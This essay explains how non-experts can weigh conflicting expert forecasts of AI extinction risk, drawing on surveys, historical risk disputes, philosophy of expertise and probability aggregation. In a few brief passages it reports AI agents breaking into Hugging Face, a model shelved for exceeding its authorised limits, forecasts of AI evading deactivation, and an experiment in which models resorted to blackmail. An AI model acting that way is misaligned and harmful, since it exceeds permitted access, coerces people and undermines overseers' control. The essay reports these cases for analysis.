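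Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), 15% believed we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But 15% of the familiar group is only three or four people. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

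Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between familiarity and worry would look the same if people who were already worried went and studied the subject, and the respondents' careers suggest that this happened to some extent. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which is about ten of the 111 respondents, or eight if the total was 86, which fits the career percentages better. Most of them came through a fellowship in AI safety. They would know the vocabulary and could easily make up a third of the respondents who did, so the correlation may partly reflect that people who chose to work on the danger take it seriously.

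In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes complacency, but the sceptics in the Institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and ended up putting the risk at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some engineers have never worried about extinction, but it can't explain why well-informed sceptics still don't expect it.

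An optimist could reverse Field's argument by noting that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and say that they are afraid because they don't know how the systems work. That explanation has the same weakness, since people may choose what to learn based on what already worries them.

### Has anything been settled since?

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups' dates were too late, but the experts, who also gave the higher estimates of extinction, were closer. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source to treat with caution, reports that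 a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had radically underestimated AI progress. It also reports that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then happened.

These misses are a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI, but they don't show that gloomier forecasters are more accurate in general. The experts may have done better on mathematics only because they followed the field. Researchers would have to compare individuals within each group to find out whether the more accurate forecasters also give higher estimates of extinction.

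Nearly all the cruxes from 2023 run until 2030, so few can have a final answer yet, but the events of 2026 bear on several. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that alone doesn't establish that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade deactivation in the wild, as the METR question requires. Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system had sought power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and the concerned group 30%. OpenAI came fairly close when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised limits, though withholding a model from the public isn't the same as disabling it. Even a clear "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate to only 0.2%.

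The question about alignment researchers is leaning towards "no". For a "yes", at least three of Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have to say that their estimates have halved. Christiano became more alarmed during 2026, at least about the next few years, and Soares's institute still puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. Unless one of them reverses course, all three of the others would have to report halved estimates. A "no" would raise the median concerned participant's estimate to about 32% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged, which would widen the gap between the groups.

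Some prominent people have shifted their views, including Christiano and Amodei, but both were already worried, and they mostly cited new events. Among the sceptics, Narayanan has narrowed his claim that AI is a normal technology, but he hasn't joined the other side. The Institute's 22 participants would be a better test, because they wrote down in advance what would change their minds, but no follow-up appears to have been published.

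## What do earlier disputes over catastrophic risk teach?

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate found humanity's long survival reassuring. A blunter version of their argument is that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and always been wrong, so the latest prediction is probably wrong too. Hooker made a similar point when she recalled that Altman once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

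Nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 50% chance of dying out every century, about one would be left after ten centuries, and its historians would find that every prophecy of extinction had failed. Historians in a perfectly safe civilisation would find the same thing. Some philosophers think survival is still some evidence of safety, because such a dangerous civilisation would probably have left no historians. But it is much weaker evidence than an unbroken record usually is.

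Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so failed predictions of those do count against the people who made them.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, is the best example for anyone who distrusts predictions of catastrophe. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines that decade in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed millions, far fewer than he had predicted. The world's population has since more than doubled, and the average person has more to eat.

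Ehrlich had no inside information, since the population and harvest figures were public. He was an expert on butterflies, not farming. He also stood to gain from alarm, because he campaigned for population control and his book sold millions of copies. His theory that a growing population outruns its food supply works well for many animals, but people can breed better crops. Plant breeders had started work more than 20 years before his book came out, and farmers in Mexico, India and Pakistan were already planting high-yielding wheat when it did. Ehrlich had also said that no crash programme could succeed. Both facts weaken the suggestion, sometimes made by his defenders, that his warning helped to prevent the famine.

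Marcus accuses AI forecasters of underestimating humanity, a mistake Ehrlich certainly made. His forecast had a date, though, so everyone could see by 1980 that it was wrong.

### The space shuttle

During the Apollo programme, analysts put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the risk assessments, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Apollo then lost nobody in space. Jones thinks the missions succeeded largely because engineers knew the dangers and designed cautiously, but the success made the analysts seem too pessimistic. NASA went on to design the space shuttle without this kind of analysis.

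The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

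Engineers and managers both had access to the evidence. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Managers answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They had more reason than the engineers to want a low estimate of the risk, because the shuttle was unpopular and they feared losing its funding. Feynman acknowledged that they might have believed what they said.

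Managers also took comfort from the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, 24 straight successes had a 79% chance. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, they were almost certain. The successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right, which is very weak evidence for their figure. Losing a shuttle within the first 25 flights had a 22% chance on the engineers' figure and a 0.025% chance on the managers', so the accident was nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers were right.

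There had been better evidence before the Challenger accident, because hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights. Officials pointed out that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed and that nobody fully understood why. He compared the officials to someone playing Russian roulette who is reassured because the first shot was harmless.

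Even the engineers were too optimistic about the shuttle. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a later estimate that the first shuttle flight had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. These calculations benefit from hindsight, since the analysts knew how both Challenger and Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003, had failed, but hindsight also makes them useful because they include dangers that an assessment at the time would have missed. Benjamin and his colleagues think the real risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found then, because analysts can't give proper weight to dangers they haven't noticed or don't understand.

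The same reasoning applies to the AI incidents of 2026. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that is weak evidence of safety, and the break-in itself is a warning that the safeguards didn't work as intended. The comparison is imperfect because the seal that destroyed Challenger was the same kind that had eroded before, whereas a superintelligence would be very different from today's models.

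### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb briefly feared it would burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, described the episode in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller asked about eight physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced, and Emil Konopinski later confirmed the result in much greater detail.

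The physicists could settle the question because they understood the forces between nuclei well. Wherever they were unsure, they assumed the worst, and they still found that hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it. At the most dangerous temperature, the air would lose only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Their 1946 report still recommended further study, because the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it. They wanted the bomb to work, but they also had a strong reason to get the answer right, because a mistake would have killed them and their families.

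Compton hadn't seen the calculations, according to Bethe, and went on worrying. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million, though other accounts give three in a million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any chance of disaster. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also finds Compton's recollections a little odd, so the famous number is unreliable.

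Nobody can reassure worried people about superintelligence in the way that Bethe reassured Teller, because nobody has a comparable calculation.

### The collider and the black hole

The Large Hadron Collider, run by the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of the best-known critics was Otto Rössler, a German biochemist. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the dispute, two major journals rejected his work and CERN's scientists never formally replied to his papers.

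CERN's managers instead commissioned a review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argue that similar collisions have already occurred in nature without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions. Those strikes are equivalent to about 100,000 complete runs of the collider's planned programme, and strikes on the Sun are equivalent to about a billion.

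This argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Most physicists expect such tiny black holes to evaporate at once, but nobody has observed this directly. Ellis and his colleagues therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If the collider could make black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten us, cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago. The survival of these stars is much better evidence than our own survival, because astronomers would still be here to notice if distant stars had disappeared.

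CERN had built an expensive collider, so it had an obvious interest in a favourable review. Four of the five reviewers worked in its theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the study of black holes on which the review relied. Critics could fairly object to this lack of independence, but anyone can observe the stars that served as evidence. People with an interest in reassuring the public were right about the collider's safety but wrong about the shuttle's.

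### What if the calculation is wrong?

Mangano once spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. To get the actual risk, a reader has to include the possibility that it isn't:

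total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

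One in a thousand is a plausible rate for serious mistakes. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists make mistakes too. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. An earlier American collider ran for five years on the basis of a safety argument that ignored survival bias. Two researchers then repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

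The weakest part of the worked example is its figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, because Ord and his colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that risk is for a collider. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Their method shows that a tiny estimate needs more support than a single calculation, but not how far to raise the estimate. A second, independent argument helps, because both would have to be wrong for the case for safety to fail. CERN's physicists gave several reasons to think black holes would be harmless, any one of which might be enough.

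Extremely high estimates need a similar correction, in the other direction. Suppose an argument implies a 99% risk from AI but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The overall estimate falls to about 81%. Now suppose LeCun's reasons for a figure of 0.01% have only a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would again be 10% if they were. The overall estimate rises to about 0.5%, roughly 50 times his upper limit. These chances of error are invented, but anyone who stands by 0.01% has to be extraordinarily sure of the reasons for it.

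Some people worry that this kind of reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price considers a related worry, that people could block any new technology by citing a tiny probability of enormous disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are very far from tiny.

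### Where AI differs

| Dispute | Who raised the alarm | Who had access | Who had an interest | Tested theory or data | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine | Ehrlich | Anyone | Ehrlich, in alarm | Harvest records; his theory left out better crops | The 1970s passed |
| Space shuttle | Engineers | Engineers and managers | Managers, in calm | Rocket failure records | The accident |
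| Burning atmosphere | Teller | The bomb's physicists | The same physicists, in building the bomb and surviving it | Nuclear physics | Calculation |
| Collider | Mostly outsiders | Physicists; most of the science was public | CERN, in calm | Particle physics and astronomy | Calculation and surviving stars |
| AI | Insiders and outsiders | Mainly the companies | People on both sides | None for superintelligence | Nothing yet |

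The alarm was justified in one of the four earlier disputes, but a different choice of cases would give a different fraction, so this doesn't show that such warnings are right 25% of the time. Knowing who raised the alarm doesn't help much either, since insiders were right about the shuttle but wrong about the atmosphere.

The most important difference, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress, is that forecasters of extinction from AI have no tested theory or relevant data. Price thinks AI differs from the shuttle only in degree, because the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. But the engineers could learn from nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. AI also has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, which had caused collisions like the collider's for billions of years without disaster.

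Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not physicists are watching, while a misaligned AI system might not. And the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments decide to do, as the risk of famine depended on farmers and plant breeders, so Ehrlich's mistake should worry people who forecast AI risk more than the false alarms in physics.

AI is more like the space shuttle than the first atomic bomb in that companies release one model after another and have a chance to find faults in each before releasing the next. Benjamin and his colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix each hidden fault once it appears. AI developers can learn from break-ins and other limited failures in the same way, if they treat these failures as design faults rather than as proof that the damage will always be small.

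## How can a non-expert weigh the two sides?

Most people can't check whether reinforcement learning gives an AI system long-term goals, or whether an engineered virus would reach a remote island. They have to decide whom to believe. The problem is old: Plato had Socrates ask whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two apparent experts contradict each other. Some philosophers think the novice can only trust blindly. Goldman thinks there are five kinds of evidence a novice can use:

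1. the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including qualifications and prizes
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Goldman's tests applied to AI

Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only people in the field can check it, and much of the dispute over AI training is esoteric in this sense. But a novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, since these may come only from practice at debating.

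Neither side in the AI dispute wins on this test. When critics ask how AI would kill everyone, Soares replies that the details don't matter, which leaves Marcus's objection largely unanswered. Belrose and Pope haven't shown that people will be able to judge what a highly capable system is doing. Arguments are more useful for judging single claims, such as whether the probabilities of a forecaster's steps multiply to the stated total.

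Third-party appraisals of the experts don't favour either side. Hinton and LeCun both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. No university or professional body tests people's ability to forecast what a superintelligence would do, so nobody has a relevant qualification. Appraisals of particular claims are more informative. For example, METR's criticism of one of Anthropic's risk ratings is a good reason to be cautious about Anthropic's next rating.

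Goldman cites a study that shows how much interests can matter. It compared published research on new cancer drugs by funding source. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, when people with a stake report something unwelcome to their own side, it deserves extra attention. Examples are Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan and Narayanan's narrowing of his own thesis. Otherwise, considering people's interests helps little here, because people on both sides have something to gain.

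Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, because a novice who consults more people from that field will keep encountering it. Talking Points Memo suggests that Silicon Valley has such a bias. Investors there back ten teams with fantastical plans because one might succeed, and people get used to sweeping claims and to probabilities that have no basis. If so, this bias would explain why insiders quote numbers so readily, but not why some say 10% and others practically zero.

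A novice's best evidence may be an expert's track record. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't work out today whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't, but nobody can build a record like that on predictions of extinction.

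Non-experts can check forecasts about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad were also closer. But alarmed insiders have been wrong too, as Altman was about GPT-2. Goldman adds that success is more impressive when there were many ways to be wrong, as with landing a spacecraft on the moon. A forecaster who correctly named an ability and the month it would arrive would therefore deserve much more credit than one who made the fairly safe prediction that AI would keep improving. Even so, that success would only show good judgment about how fast AI improves.

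*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can settle disputes between experts by rating the experts. That seems right for deciding which side of the AI dispute is correct. But readers don't have to choose a side, and they can still use the tests to decide how far to trust a particular statement.

### Ten warnings or one?

Agreement from other experts is the easiest test to misuse. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and then hears an insider's warning that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 3). Multiplying the reader's original odds of 2 to 98 by 3 gives 6 to 98, or a probability of about 6%.

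If ten insiders independently gave warnings of this strength, the reader would multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total. The odds would become about 1,205 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%. But ten colleagues who learned the same arguments in the same offices are not independent, so their agreement does not justify anything close to that certainty.

Goldman explains the mistake with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing from theirs. The same is true of less slavish followers. If a colleague repeats the guru's opinion 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the colleague's agreement is worthless as evidence. For two warnings, the calculation is:

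combined ratio = ratio for the first warning × (chance that the second person agrees if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance that they agree if it isn't)

Colleagues usually do some thinking of their own. Suppose one person at a company gives a warning, and each of the other nine then has a 90% chance of joining in if catastrophe is coming and an 85% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for each extra warning is then only about 1.06 (90% divided by 85%).

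| Warnings | Combined ratio | A 2% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6% |
| Ten, from people who would agree either way | 3 | 6% |
| Ten, from people who think for themselves a little | 5 | 9% |
| Ten, fully independent | 59,049 | over 99.9% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that experts who depend on each other can still add evidence. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to follow. If an experienced researcher studied several schools of thought before adopting Hubinger's, that choice is some evidence for Hubinger's view, even if the researcher now just repeats it.

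Another person's agreement adds the most when it rests on separate evidence. Someone who starts from a colleague's argument can also add something by searching hard for a flaw and finding none. Goldman therefore thinks a small group of reliable, independent people can outweigh a large group that follows its leaders. He says he wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

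Reassurances need the same care. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, then hears a reassurance that a sceptic would be three times as likely to give if catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. The reader's estimate should fall to 10%. Ten independent reassurances of that strength would lower the original 25% to about 1 in 177,000, but ten from sceptics who have all read the same essay should hardly lower it below 10%.

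### Whose field is extinction?

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical studies didn't support this, he accused the researchers of fraud and carelessness. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses him as an example of an expert who makes confident judgments in a field where he lacks the evidence or the skills.

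Estimating the risk of human extinction from AI takes knowledge from several fields, just as finding out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Computer scientists and economists know most about how capable AI will become, and specialists in machine learning know most about its aims. Whether it could overpower people is partly a question for soldiers, security engineers and political scientists, and whether anyone would survive is one for biologists and climate scientists. Nobody has mastered all these fields, so anyone who gives a single number for extinction, whether Hubinger, LeCun, Marcus or a superforecaster, is making some judgments outside their expertise.

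Ballantyne thinks people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence, and he finds that the usual defences seldom work. One possible defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Soares comes close to this defence when he says a superintelligence would think of methods that people can't, which would make today's biology and military history poor guides. Ballantyne warns that people dismiss unfamiliar fields too easily. Soares may be right about some methods, but a virologist can still say how long an experiment takes.

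Or a trespasser might claim that their own field settles the question. If LeCun could prove that AI won't become powerful enough, it wouldn't matter what virologists thought. But his case against language models is far from a proof, and Ballantyne points out that if somebody had conclusive evidence, the experts would probably have stopped arguing.

Superforecasters rely on a different defence, that their skills carry over to new kinds of question. In a 1908 experiment on how skills carry over, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys tried to hit a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Skills carry over less well when the new task is less like the old one, and people can apply a habit where it doesn't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats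 and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters of them gave a number. Forecasting extinction by 2100 differs from forecasting next year's election much more than hitting a target at one depth differs from hitting it at another.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair here, because AI safety researchers could claim extinction as their subject and dismiss everyone else as trespassers, although nobody has shown that they forecast it better than others. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say trespassers must also know whom to defer to and how, which means taking the experts' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously.

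Ballantyne suspects that we must venture outside our own fields to answer most important questions, so he suggests that we never do it alone. An AI researcher could ask a virologist to check the biological part of a scenario, or could make only a conditional claim. "If a model could design such a virus, our safeguards wouldn't stop it" is a claim about safeguards, which the researcher may well understand. Similarly, a reader can believe Coxon about his colleagues' fears and Xing about the difficulties of biological engineering, and treat what either says about other subjects as an intelligent outsider's opinion.

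### When equally good judges disagree

Once a reader has allowed for all this, some people on both sides may still seem equally trustworthy. Philosophers have debated what such people should do when they learn that they disagree. If two friends with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a very close horse race, and one thinks Horse A won while the other thinks Horse B did, it seems obvious that neither should stay confident.

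According to the equal weight view, the same goes for all disagreements, so you should give the opinion of someone as capable and well informed as you the same weight as your own. If you put a probability at 50% and your equal puts it at 10%, you should both move to 30%. Weatherson names Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Adam Elga as defenders of this view. Elga argues that the alternative is absurd, because if you favoured your own judgement whenever you and your friend disagreed about a race, you would conclude each time that your friend was probably wrong. After many races you would be sure that you were the better judge, without ever finding out who won.

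Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. We treat a reliable person's belief as evidence, just as we treat litmus paper turning red as evidence of an acid, so he sees no reason to count beliefs and ignore the litmus paper. If one person has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the mistaken reading shouldn't get equal weight.

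But Kelly doesn't think the person who is right can ignore the disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and all of them judge it unsound. They are wrong, but she should still become less sure, because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes and their verdict is a sign that she may have made one. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what she should believe depends on both the proof and her colleagues' opinions. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues for a position closer to Elga's, but also finds it extremely implausible that an equal's disagreement should make no difference.

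If the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had given each other's views equal weight, both would have ended with a forecast of about 10%. Instead they stayed almost as far apart as they began. Elga would not necessarily call them unreasonable. He thinks you should treat someone as an equal only if, setting the disputed question aside, you would trust their judgement as much as your own. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about souls and rights as well, so each already thinks the other reasons badly about such things. Similarly, a researcher who expects AI to start improving itself soon may think a sceptic who doesn't has already got an easier question wrong. But almost anyone in a long-running dispute can use this excuse to avoid changing their mind.

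It makes sense for a newcomer who hasn't taken a side to start by giving both groups substantial weight, and then, as Kelly recommends, to adjust their estimate of the risk in light of any evidence they can follow. For example, METR's finding that research has sped up should raise the estimate somewhat, and the difficulty of killing every survivor should lower it if the forecast is of extinction.

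### Three ways to combine four estimates

A reader who gives weight to several people's forecasts has to combine their numbers, and the result can depend a good deal on the method. Suppose four people whom the reader trusts equally put the risk of the same event by the same date at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25%. The mean is 7.8%, while the median, halfway between the middle two, is 3%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The four estimates are odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 3. Their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, is about 1 to 49, or a probability of 2.0%.

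| Method | Result | If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% | If two more people also said 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the four forecasters has the correct probability but has no idea which. The 25% forecast accounts for four fifths of the result, and changing the lowest forecast from 0.1% to 0.0001% barely changes the mean.

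The median suits someone who trusts the forecasters to be roughly in order but doesn't believe the extreme numbers.

The geometric mean of odds gives the difference between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as the difference between 1% and 10%, which assumes that people mean their small numbers as seriously as their large ones. It also gives the same result whether the reader updates the estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. If all four people see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, that result is 5.8%, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 16.7% if the reader updates first and 20.2% if the reader averages first. But one forecaster who carelessly enters a tiny probability can pull the geometric mean close to zero, and few people have good enough reasons to tell 0.1% from 0.0001%.

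None of these methods corrects for people who copied each other. If the two extra people in the last column work with the original 25% forecaster and learned their views from the same arguments, they add little new evidence, yet they raise the median fivefold. It would be better to count the three as one forecaster. Even then, the four estimates justify nothing more precise than "somewhere between 2% and 8%", so the next step is to check which decisions would change within that range or a wider one.

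### What 0.4%, 5% and 25% would justify

The median answer was about 0.4% among superforecasters, 5% among published AI researchers and 25% among AI safety leaders. The groups were answering different questions, but for comparison we can treat each number as the chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive today.

In one invented example, a programme of outside testing costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of whatever risk there is. In another, a ten-year halt to advanced AI halves the risk, but 50 million more people die because medical progress slows down.

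| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Testing: cost per expected life saved | Halt: expected lives saved, minus lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 33 million | $30,000 | −33 million |
| 5% | 415 million | $2,400 | +158 million |
| 25% | 2.1 billion | $480 | +988 million |

American regulators often accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they are expected to prevent. By that standard, the testing programme is well worth its cost at all three estimates. Even at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, it would cost about $1.2 million per expected life saved. The case for the halt depends on the forecast, since it prevents more deaths than it causes only if the risk is above about 1.2%. It also depends on whether the halt would work, since merely handing the lead to less careful developers could be a mistake even if the risk is 25%.

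Several real measures resemble the testing programme in costing little compared with the possible loss:

- outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies
- prompt public reports when a model breaks out of its limits
- research on alignment
- better surveillance for new diseases
- keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons
- preparing the means to slow AI development down later, if governments decide to

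Most of these measures would also help against hackers, terrorists or ordinary accidents, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still support them. Someone who puts the chance at 25% would consider them far too little, but probably wouldn't oppose them. The physicist and science writer Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) similarly argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that if there is a credible way for AI to do severe harm, independent evaluation and limits on what AI may do needn't wait for a precise probability. He also wants researchers to test whether such measures work. This matters because the testing programme in the table is good value only if it lowers the risk.

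A common objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Philosophers illustrate it with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an unimaginably large reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Something similar can happen when people count future generations among the lives lost to extinction. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million expected lives, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice.

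Price replied to a similar worry that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI aren't tiny. That holds even at 0.4%, or 1 in 250, since people buy insurance against less likely disasters. The figures in the table also leave out future generations, so the case for outside testing doesn't depend on astronomical numbers.

This answers the objection to worrying about the risk, but not always the objection to a particular proposal, whose value depends on how much it would change the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could still ask for a fortune to lower it by one in a billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even tell whether the proposal would lower the risk or raise it, so a reader can refuse to support the proposal without denying the danger.

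### The next warning, or the next reassurance

A reader can deal with either in seven steps:

1. Write down what the speaker says will happen and by when, and whether the word was "could" or "will". "Today's models are safe" says nothing about superintelligence, just as "AI could escape control" is not a forecast that everyone will die.
2. Work out what kind of evidence it is. Davila Montenegro distinguishes an insider who reports an experiment from one who extends a trend or gives a personal judgement. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that models in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. The testers had deliberately restricted the harmless options, so the experiment revealed a possible failure but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.
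3. Find the part of the argument that the speaker knows about from their own work. Give them credit for that part, and treat the rest as an outsider's opinion.
4. Ask how likely you would be to hear this statement from this person if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't. Take their interests and past predictions into account. Divide the first number by the second to get the likelihood ratio. If you can't say which number is bigger, use 1 and leave your estimate alone.
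5. Check whether you have already counted the same evidence. If the speaker is repeating a colleague or an essay you have read, move the ratio most of the way back to 1.
6. Multiply your previous odds by the ratio. If you were at 5%, a warning with a ratio of 2 takes you to 9.5%, and a reassurance with a ratio of one half takes you to 2.6%.
7. Ask whether the new estimate changes anything you would do or support. If it doesn't, you can stop. If it does, find out whether the measure in question would actually lower the risk.
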